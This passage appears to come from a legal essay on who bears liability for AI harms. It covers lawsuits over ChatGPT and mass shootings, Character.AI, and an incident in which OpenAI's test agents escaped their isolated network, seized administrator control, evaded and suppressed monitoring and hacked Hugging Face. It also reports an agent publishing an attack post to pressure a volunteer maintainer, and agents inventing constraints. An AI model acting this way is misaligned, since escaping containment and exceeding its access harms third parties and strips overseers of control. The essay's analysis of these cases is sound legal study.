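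Unlike a power line, Ikner is accused of deciding to kill people, and OpenAI would argue that his decision broke the chain of causation. That argument does not always succeed. In 2024 two Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter for the deaths of four students their 15-year-old son killed at his school. Neither parent wanted the killings, and they were not convicted as his accomplices. They had given him access to a gun, and on the morning of the shooting the school had shown them his violent drawing, but they did not take him home.

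Manslaughter seems a more plausible charge against OpenAI than murder. It also fits Uthmeier's stated plan to look into "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". But the Crumbleys had been warned about their own son, while prosecutors of OpenAI would have to show that the way it ran ChatGPT in April 2025 was grossly reckless towards strangers in general. They would probably need documents showing that employees had predicted this sort of attack and managers had dismissed their warnings.

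### The penalties Florida proposed

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier called for a law making any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system criminally liable if the system took part in a crime. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists the penalties as heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's business in the state. The proposal would also cover companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Lawmakers cannot consider it before March 2027 unless the governor or legislature calls a special session.

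The Capitolist pointed out that Uthmeier's office did not publish a full text or say what prosecutors would have to prove about a company's knowledge or intent. If the law required a company to intend the crime, it would add little to the law on principals. If it required neither knowledge nor intent, a company would commit a crime every time a user tricked its chatbot into helping with one, whatever precautions the company had taken.

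Legislatures mostly reserve strict criminal liability for minor offences. The Supreme Court's best-known case on executives' liability, *United States v. Park* (1975), concerned rats in a supermarket chain's warehouse. The chain's president was guilty because he had the authority to prevent the problem, and he was fined $250. Closing down a company's business in a state for its part in a murder would be a far more severe penalty for a far more serious crime.

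The Constitution may also limit criminal liability. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. It reasoned that booksellers would then sell only what they had read, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. A developer facing criminal penalties for any harmful answer might similarly stop its chatbot from discussing guns, medicines or chemistry at all. This objection applies only if a chatbot's answers count as speech, which courts have not settled.

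It would be easier to defend a middle version that punishes companies for recklessly ignoring a known danger or failing to take reasonable precautions. It would cover a company that had dismissed repeated warnings without punishing one that had been outwitted. None of these versions could apply to the Florida State shooting, because the state cannot make conduct criminal after the event.

### Suing without a guilty mind

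The injured and bereaved can sue OpenAI for negligence under existing law, without showing that anyone at the company intended the shooting.

The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two men killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). She argues in her complaint that Ikner's questions, taken together, showed that he planned to hurt people and that the target might be his own university. According to CyberScoop, she also cites ChatGPT's "unsafe product conditions" as a cause of the harm. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed another lawsuit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

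OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the widow's case. The company argues that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The first argument is much weaker here than in a criminal trial. Negligence depends on what a careful company would have noticed, so it is not a defence that nobody was looking. OpenAI designed the software that processed every message, and a court could ask whether it should have made that software recognise the pattern. The answer may depend on what was technically possible in April 2025 and on how many innocent users the software would also have flagged. Students have good reasons to ask about campus opening hours, and many people ask about school shootings because they are afraid of them.

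The second argument relies on a general rule that nobody has to protect strangers from someone else's crimes, but the rule has exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman, and later did. California's highest court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A Florida appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, which helps OpenAI. But Florida's Supreme Court has held since 1992 that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others has a duty to take care. The widow therefore has good reason to argue that OpenAI released a dangerous product, and not just that it failed to give a warning.

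The Tumbler Ridge victims' case centres on OpenAI's failure to warn the police. The attack killed eight people, five of them children aged 11 to 13, and injured 27. According to a lawsuit described in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning". The company closed the account without telling the police, and the attacker opened another. CP24's *B.C. pursuing legal action against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting law enforcement.

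OpenAI can hardly argue that it knew nothing about this user. It could still argue that it had no duty to strangers in another country to report her, or that a report would have changed nothing. The second argument would require evidence about what the Canadian police already knew, what they could lawfully have done months before the attack, and whether they would have done it.

The parents of a badly wounded girl brought the first claim in March. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that others followed in California in April, and that people present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints in San Francisco on 2 September. If the courts there apply Californian law, the victims can cite *Tarasoff*, although a chatbot company's relationship with a user is very different from a therapist's with a patient. A therapist has a few dozen patients and is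 trained to judge whether they are dangerous.

The April lawsuits also accuse OpenAI and Altman of aiding and abetting the shooting, according to Darpan's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting* (2026). Although the case is civil, this claim requires a guilty mind, because California holds a person liable for aiding a civil wrong only if they actually knew about the specific wrong. That makes the claim harder to prove than negligence. Knowing that a user has written about gun violence may not amount to knowing that she will attack a school eight months or even a week later.

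British Columbia itself does not appear to have sued OpenAI yet, despite some headlines saying it has. Attorney General Niki Sharma announced on 7 July that the province had hired lawyers to take action against the company, but two months later the Government of British Columbia (2026) was still exploring its options. Lee (2026), in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

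Florida also brought a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, alleging that they had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and done too little to protect children. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Florida could win the deception claim without proving that ChatGPT had anything to do with the shooting, because that claim concerns what the company told its customers.

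### Product or speech?

Even a well-founded claim might fail if the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Megan Garcia brought the leading case so far after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. Garcia sued the service's developer, Character Technologies, the company's founders, and Google.

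The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech that users had a right to receive, and that an app is a service, not a product. The second argument matters because a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, whereas someone hurt by a service usually has to prove negligence.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. She thought the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

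American courts had made a similar distinction for books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the information in a book is not a product, even if the paper and binding are.

The line between design and content is harder to draw in a chatbot, because the design produces the words. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) complained about features such as a memory that builds up a psychiatric profile of a child, a defect that can be described without mentioning anything the chatbot said. The claims over the Florida State shooting are more mixed. An accurate statement about when a building is busy looks like the contents of the mushroom book, but a failure to detect that the same user has just asked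 about guns and the punishment for school shootings looks more like faulty design. OpenAI's defence that its answers were factual and publicly available addresses only the first kind of complaint.

No appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's ruling, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, which came early in the case and left open whether the chatbot's output was speech. Even if a court did call the output speech, that would not necessarily protect the company. The advice in *Hit Man* was speech, and Paladin still had to face the relatives' lawsuit because of what it had admitted about its own intentions.

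## Who is responsible when an AI system attacks without being told to?

Prosecutors say that a human being decided to carry out the Florida State shooting, whatever part ChatGPT played in it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and nobody has shown that any human being decided they should. OpenAI is the obvious defendant because it built the software, started the tests and reduced the safeguards. But laws against hacking generally apply to people who know they are getting into someone else's computer, and OpenAI's staff apparently didn't learn of the break-in until about a week after it was over.

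### Sixty-four days

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its own models could hack, on a network that should have had no connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the incident mainly involved an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's most capable models at the time. The models ran with reduced safeguards, which made sense because filters that block hacking would hide how good a model is at it. But this left OpenAI relying on the network's isolation and its own monitoring.

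*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the sequence of events, mostly from OpenAI's disclosures. The table follows that account and adds a few details from a lawsuit described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What the AI agents did | What OpenAI did |
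|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Used an improvised message board and reached the internet, which the test did not allow | A team noticed but did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network; about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced the cause and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Had taken administrator control of an internal system (on 26 June, according to the lawsuit) | After another alert, took the system offline, made partial fixes and restarted the tests on 7 July |
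| 10–13 July | About 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face | Did not notice |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model had carried it out. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI confirmed that its own models had done it. It shut down the research models on 23 July and stopped training and running them on 25 July. On 29 July, 64 days after the first warning, it found one last copy still running.

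The break-in lasted about two and a half days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the software carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, the company that people are suing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly everything known about the incident comes from an OpenAI report, a talk by OpenAI researchers, a Hugging Face blog post, and a report by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI commissioned an independent report, but METR acknowledged that its account did not assess how effective the safeguards were or how well OpenAI had investigated. The dates are probably reliable, because OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings that it then failed to act on, but they are much weaker evidence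 of what individual employees were thinking.

### Suing over someone else's break-in

Hugging Face had the best claim, because California's computer crime statute lets the owner of a computer sue for losses caused by unlawful access. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. But after OpenAI admitted its part, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). A few days later he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, and for details of the hack that others could study (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). Hugging Face had not sued by late September and does not appear to have done so since.

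Hugging Face did not sue, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he thought there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. LASST does not own the computers, so it relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. It is seeking court orders against OpenAI and payment of its own legal fees, but no damages.

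A private party can use that law only if it has itself lost money or property. LASST says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's highest court accepted a similar argument, holding that a doctors' association could sue over an insurer's policy because its staff had spent time responding to it. The time must serve a mission the organisation already had, and hours spent preparing the lawsuit do not count. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and may well begin by disputing LASST's right to sue, since winning on that point would end the case before the court had to decide what OpenAI knew.

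Four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law on 12 November. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and several stranger incidents, including one in which an AI agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and another in which an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

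California can sue without showing a loss of its own. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with public rights. He had already opened an investigation and served a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI replied with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also says the company admitted that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

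Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them (Newsday, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the judge counted misleading statements, or the people they misled. Even so, an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

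Other officials are investigating. A coalition of states wrote to OpenAI in early August, and the Iowa Attorney General said the company had "so badly managed a security test" that its software attacked another company. Alabama, one of those states, followed with a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General (2026)). Montana has also opened an inquiry, and Florida cites the incident in asking a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. A Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission are looking into the incident too. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed the hacking, but prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any of the three lawsuits.

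### Whose knowledge counts?

LASST says OpenAI's conduct was unlawful because it broke section 502 of California's Penal Code. That section covers a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer, or causes something else to access it. In the Penal Code, "knowingly" refers to the facts, so a defendant can act knowingly without realising the act is illegal. OpenAI would be in serious trouble if an employee had watched the AI agents enter Hugging Face's computers and let them carry on. Nothing made public so far suggests that anyone did.

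LASST has to establish knowledge another way, so it claims that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

The claim of actual knowledge depends mainly on what OpenAI's staff knew when the company restarted the tests on 7 July. By then they had seen the AI agents reach the internet without permission and take over an internal system. Bonta alleges that the agents had also been misusing other organisations' resources for weeks. Section 502 applies to "any" computer, so LASST could argue that it was enough for the employees to know the agents would get into some outsider's computer, even if they did not have Hugging Face in mind.

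OpenAI can reply that it made repairs before it restarted. If it trusted those repairs, it may have been foolish, but it did not know they would fail. The reply would be much weaker if documents showed that staff expected the repairs to fail. Nguyen and colleagues call the repairs partial, which could mean that OpenAI knew of flaws it had not fixed, or that the repairs turned out to be inadequate.

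Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth. That does not describe the response to the June alert well, because the researchers investigated the activity and found which test was causing it. They then advised that the test could continue. Ignoring a danger after looking into it is closer to recklessness, but section 502 requires knowledge. A message telling staff not to find out where the software was going online would greatly help LASST show wilful blindness.

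LASST could also try to add together what different employees knew, as in the Bank of New England case. One team saw the internet access in May, and others dealt with the alerts in June and July. Section 502 does not require anyone to have wanted the harm, so combined knowledge could matter more than it would in a murder case. But even together, what the employees knew did not include the break-in itself, and a California court would not have to accept a doctrine that even some federal courts distrust.

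In its complaint, LASST quotes METR's finding that, in their written reasoning, some of the AI agents called their conduct "out of scope and unethical", and another called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If a court treated such text as knowledge and attributed it to OpenAI, LASST would have most of what it needs. But the usual rules that make a company answerable for what its legal agents know apply to people, and it is disputed whether judges should find states of mind in software. The text is more useful as evidence of what OpenAI's staff would have learned by reading it, which supports a claim of carelessness better than one of knowing access.

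A criminal prosecution would be no easier under other statutes. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional access. Robert Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers and denied only that he meant to damage them, whereas OpenAI meant its tests to stay inside its own network. England's Computer Misuse Act would raise the same difficulty.

These laws work better when a company sends its software somewhere on purpose. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser whose AI agent shops for users, after telling Perplexity to keep the software out of Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. She thought Amazon was likely to show that the agent needed Amazon's permission to enter an account as well as the customer's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The companies disagreed about who could authorise the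 access, but Perplexity could hardly deny knowing about it.

The knowledge requirement would also be easier to meet for anything the AI agents did after 20 July. OpenAI knew by then that its models had broken into another company, yet it kept the research models running until 23 July. If they broke into anyone else's computers during those three days, OpenAI would find it much harder to claim that it had not known what it was causing.

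Bonta's suit largely avoids this difficulty because it concerns what OpenAI knew about the danger of its tests, not whether anyone knew the break-in was happening. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The dates in the table are good evidence for that. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, and he could win on that even if no employee had known about the Hugging Face break-in. LASST has a similar fallback, since it calls OpenAI's practices unfair as well as unlawful.

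### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI calls what happened misalignment, meaning that the models acted against the goals of the tasks it had given them. According to Newsday, its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that Bonta's lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He added that OpenAI had published a technical report, told the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

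There is some evidence that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Lotz mentions reports that AI companies are examining tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by AI agents, and the false report to the Philadelphia police came from an Anthropic model, not an OpenAI one. If every careful company has the same problem, a court may hesitate to treat it as proof of carelessness, and Bonta's account of OpenAI's "internal culture" looks less convincing.

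But common practice is only evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most other tugs had no such radios either, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The comparison with other laboratories would help OpenAI much more if they had also restarted tests two days after finding that their AI agents had taken control of an internal system. Pusateri did not say that they had, at least in the statement as reported.

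The argument also counts against OpenAI, which could have foreseen a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The argument may help to explain why OpenAI had not solved misalignment, but not why it trusted a network that its models had already escaped.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, makes foreseeability especially important. Under it, a civil defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Utah's 2024 law on generative AI is similar but covers only consumer protection claims.

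The law removes one excuse. It does not make a company liable for everything its AI does, and it expressly leaves defendants free to raise other defences, to offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and to argue that someone else was partly to blame. For OpenAI, that probably means the following:

| Argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The AI agents did this by themselves | No |
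| Nobody could have foreseen an attack like this | Yes, but the earlier warnings make it hard to believe |
| Weak security at another company contributed to the harm | Yes, where fault is relevant to the claim |
| No employee knew about the break-in | Probably, where the plaintiff has to prove knowledge |
| The plaintiff chose to spend the time it now complains of | Yes |

The fourth argument is the most important one for LASST. A defence normally lets a defendant escape liability even if the plaintiff has proved its case. LASST must prove knowledge to show a breach of section 502, so an answer that nobody knew denies part of its case and is not a defence in that sense. LASST argues that OpenAI developed and deployed the AI that caused the harm and "is thus responsible". That seems to read too much into AB 316. The law prevents OpenAI from blaming the software, but LASST must still prove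 knowledge.

The forbidden argument will sometimes be hard to separate from the permitted ones. Suppose an engineer testifies that the AI agents found a way out that no human expert had thought of. OpenAI could use this to show that the escape was unforeseeable, but a juror might hear it as a claim that the AI acted on its own. The judge would probably have to admit the evidence and tell the jury what it may infer from it, much as judges already do with evidence that is relevant for one purpose but not another.

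Whether AB 316 applies to the suits depends partly on the words "harm to the plaintiff". The AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. LASST says it lost staff time as a result, but OpenAI can answer that the nonprofit's own decision caused that loss. Bonta sues for the people of California and says OpenAI endangered the public, so he has a better argument that those he represents were harmed, although danger is not quite the same as harm. A suit by Hugging Face would fit the wording best. The law was in force months before the first warning, so timing is not a problem. AB 316 is unlikely to matter in a criminal trial, because it is part of the Civil Code and covers claims by a plaintiff.

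AB 316 may still be useful in cases it does not decide. Before it passed, a company might have compared its AI agent to the adult in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, whose free choice to inject heroin relieved the supplier of responsibility for his death. Courts might well have rejected the comparison anyway, but in California a claimant no longer has to spend months arguing about it. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. A company in California cannot settle that question by pointing to the AI's autonomy.

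### Rogue software or bad management?

The word "rogue" appeared in coverage of the incident almost at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) described debates about how far AI agents can act on their own. Nguyen and colleagues object to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned". They argue that investigators who start with the model's behaviour risk helping the company make its defence.

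They prefer the term "AI model hazards", by which they mean conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards. On this view, the important facts are that OpenAI deliberately loosened the rules for some tests, overrode an alert in June and restarted the work in July. They also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, the earlier decisions strongly support this view. If a chemical company found a leak, patched part of the pipe, restarted the plant two days later and poisoned its neighbour's well within the week, most people would look for the cause in the company's decisions.

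Another reason to distrust the word is that companies already use it about employees to avoid liability, sometimes successfully. In 2014 an auditor with a grudge against Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, put the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons did not have to compensate them, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not his employer's business. A company might hope for the same result if it could persuade a court to see its AI agents the same way. But the auditor had a life and quarrels of his own, whereas OpenAI had put the agents on its network to test them.

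One argument for calling the software rogue is that, unlike a leaking chemical, it can look for another way out when someone closes the first. According to LASST, the AI agents quickly built a new message board after OpenAI took down the old one. Bonta points out that OpenAI reported in October that other AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Someone who thinks only in terms of ordinary safeguards may expect stronger ones to be enough, even when the software is good at finding ways around them. People who call the software rogue may also be trying to raise the alarm rather than excuse the company.

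Nguyen and colleagues overstate the opposite case when they write that there is no evidence that these AI agents "could not be controlled". OpenAI tried to contain them in early July and failed. Turning them off seems to have worked once the company did it, apart from one copy that someone missed for a few days. OpenAI could therefore have prevented the attack by leaving the tests off on 7 July, which required no new science. Its decision not to do so is the best evidence against the company, and is just as strong if the software behaved in ways that nobody intended.

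Calling the software "rogue" may be accurate, but it does little to excuse the company. The keeper of an escaped bear would have little success with the same excuse, because the bear was caged in case it behaved that way. Whether the software went rogue matters more when a court decides what to order. Better management may be enough if the cause was a careless decision, but a judge might have to consider stopping some tests altogether if the models can defeat most of the barriers their developers know how to build.

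The management account also complicates LASST's case under section 502, which requires knowing access to someone else's computers. The nonprofit's most convincing evidence about OpenAI's employees suggests a series of careless decisions. Carelessness could support a negligence claim by Hugging Face or Bonta's claim about dangerous practices, but section 502 does not punish it, so LASST has to prove more serious misconduct than that evidence shows.

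### An attack with no known operator

Unlike in the Hugging Face case, it was unclear whom to sue when an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free software library that scientists use to draw graphs. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh turned it down because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent then published a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice and of protecting his position out of insecurity. It had searched for information about him and his past work to support the attack.

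The post was a fairly original way to pressure a volunteer, and it could have worked if an employer had believed it. Shambaugh wrote about the experience on his own blog and asked whoever was running the software to come forward. At first nobody could tell him who that was. The AI agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that people can install on their own computers, and anyone can open an account on a code-sharing site under an invented name. The company that supplied the language model and the people who wrote OpenClaw may not have known what this copy was doing.

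About a week later, someone got in touch anonymously. They said the AI agent was a social experiment, and that they had not told it to write the post or read the post before it appeared. They also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Shambaugh thought the agent had most likely written the post without direction, but he could not rule out that a person had ordered it, because the only witness was the operator, who had a strong reason to deny it.

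If the operator's account is true, nobody intended the attack on Shambaugh, and nobody seems to have intended the one on Hugging Face either. The operator was arguably careless to give combative instructions to software that could publish whatever it wrote, and then hardly watch it. In a California court, AB 316 would stop the operator from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, because the law covers people who use AI as well as companies that develop it.

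Shambaugh would still have to show that the blog post was defamatory and find out whom to sue. Calling someone insecure or prejudiced is often an opinion, and American law generally does not treat opinions as defamatory unless they imply false facts. An American claimant can sue an unnamed person and ask the court to make websites and internet providers identify that person, but many courts protect anonymous speech by first requiring evidence of a valid claim. The search may also lead only to a disposable email address, and few people would pay a lawyer to attempt it over one blog post.

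OpenAI used its logs to identify its own models within days of Hugging Face's announcement. No one except perhaps the operator had a comparable record for MJ Rathbun.

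## Should courts read intent into a machine, or make it a legal person?

Shambaugh's difficulty in finding someone to sue was mostly practical, but some philosophers think there is a deeper problem. They argue that a victim might identify everyone who built, sold and used a system and still find nobody it would be fair to blame for what it did.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves that way, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle can blame only himself, but if the candle explodes, he can blame its maker.

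Machines that keep learning after they are sold do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns by experiment that galloping saves its battery, and then collides with a small child. The manufacturer did not program the robot to gallop, and the parents did not tell it to. The collision is also hard to call a simple defect, since a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for everything it does, so society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

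Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejects all three. He argues that the programmers and the officer are less responsible the more the machine decides for itself, but that it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible either. He believes that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

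In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher separates two problems that Matthias treated together. The first is that a victim may have nobody to claim compensation from, which lawmakers can solve with insurance or strict liability. The second, which he calls the retribution gap, is that people want wrongdoers to get the punishment they deserve, but there may be nobody who deserves it, and a compensation fund does not help with that. Danaher cites evidence that people readily see agents behind events, punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and try to fit the penalty to the offender's guilt.

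One of his worries is that people will pick a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Writers on the subject often mention the backup driver in the Uber case, though she is not an ideal example because she had been careless.

### Someone chose to use it

The obvious reply is that people choose to sell learning machines and decide where to use them. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote. In another of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warnings, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the delay.

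In law, a harm can be foreseeable even if the way it comes about is not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy of eight knocked or dropped a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them, even though nobody could have expected the explosion. The maker of the robot pet may not have predicted that it would gallop, but anyone who sells a machine that changes how it walks ought to realise that it might run into a child.

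The reply works less well for Sparrow's aircraft. Suppose the officer had tested it carefully and had good reason to think it would spare prisoners. He chose to send it, but he didn't choose to bomb men who had surrendered. At most he was careless, and the massacre looks much worse than carelessness. This difference between his fault and the wrong that was done is the most plausible remaining version of the gap.

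Sparrow's own conclusion narrows the responsibility gap, however. If it is wrong to send autonomous weapons into battle because nobody will be answerable for what they do, then an officer who knows this and sends one anyway has done something seriously wrong. He deserves blame for that decision, though perhaps less than if he had ordered the bombing.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance by signing a "blank check". A general who signed one would have a reason to be careful. But signing cannot make him guilty of what the aircraft does, just as offering to serve his brother's sentence for burglary would not make a man a burglar. The proposal is a better basis for requiring resignation or compensation than for imprisonment.

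If everyone took reasonable care, nobody deserves blame for the harm, whether it came from an AI system or an ordinary machine. But an AI system's conduct can look deliberate, so people feel there ought to be a culprit.

### Judging the conduct from outside

Several legal scholars think courts can deal with conduct that looks deliberate without deciding whether software has a mind. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* ("agents" in the legal sense), Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out that courts cannot see into people's minds either. When a legal rule depends on intention, they would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. When the rule would require a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program behaved reasonably.

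Ayres and Balkin think the best reason for the law to consider a defendant's real state of mind is to protect human liberty, as the actual malice rule does for newspapers. Software has no liberty to lose, and it does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit. They therefore see no reason why replacing a human helper with a program should reduce the care people owe.

This is true of the software but not of the company that has to pay, which might become overcautious, as the Supreme Court in *Smith v. California* feared booksellers would. Ayres and Balkin answer that American courts do not usually lower the standard for a speaker because listeners want to hear what he says. Their standard also requires only reasonable care, so a developer would not have to prevent every false statement.

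In Mark Walters's case against OpenAI, the judge relied partly on the company's warnings to users. Ayres and Balkin say that a warning does not excuse careless design, but Walters had no evidence of carelessness, so their approach might have changed the reasoning more than the result.

The two applications they work out, defamation and copyright, mainly concern civil claims. Replacing intention with reasonable care would be alarming in a criminal court, where the car owner who asked for $50,000 "by any means" could be convicted of fraud for failing to supervise his software properly.

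Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, take more account of this danger. They argue that legal intent is a tool for deciding who should bear the consequences of an act, and was never simply a description of someone's inner life. Courts already hold people to contracts they claim to have signed as a joke, and treat companies as intending things. So a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for the purposes of one area of law and not another, depending on five factors:

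- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky or sensitive the setting is

Two experiments tested some of this. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the researchers introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, and it usually tried a new method instead of repeating one that had failed. In the second, an AI buyer and an AI seller negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached agreement, and they repeatedly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

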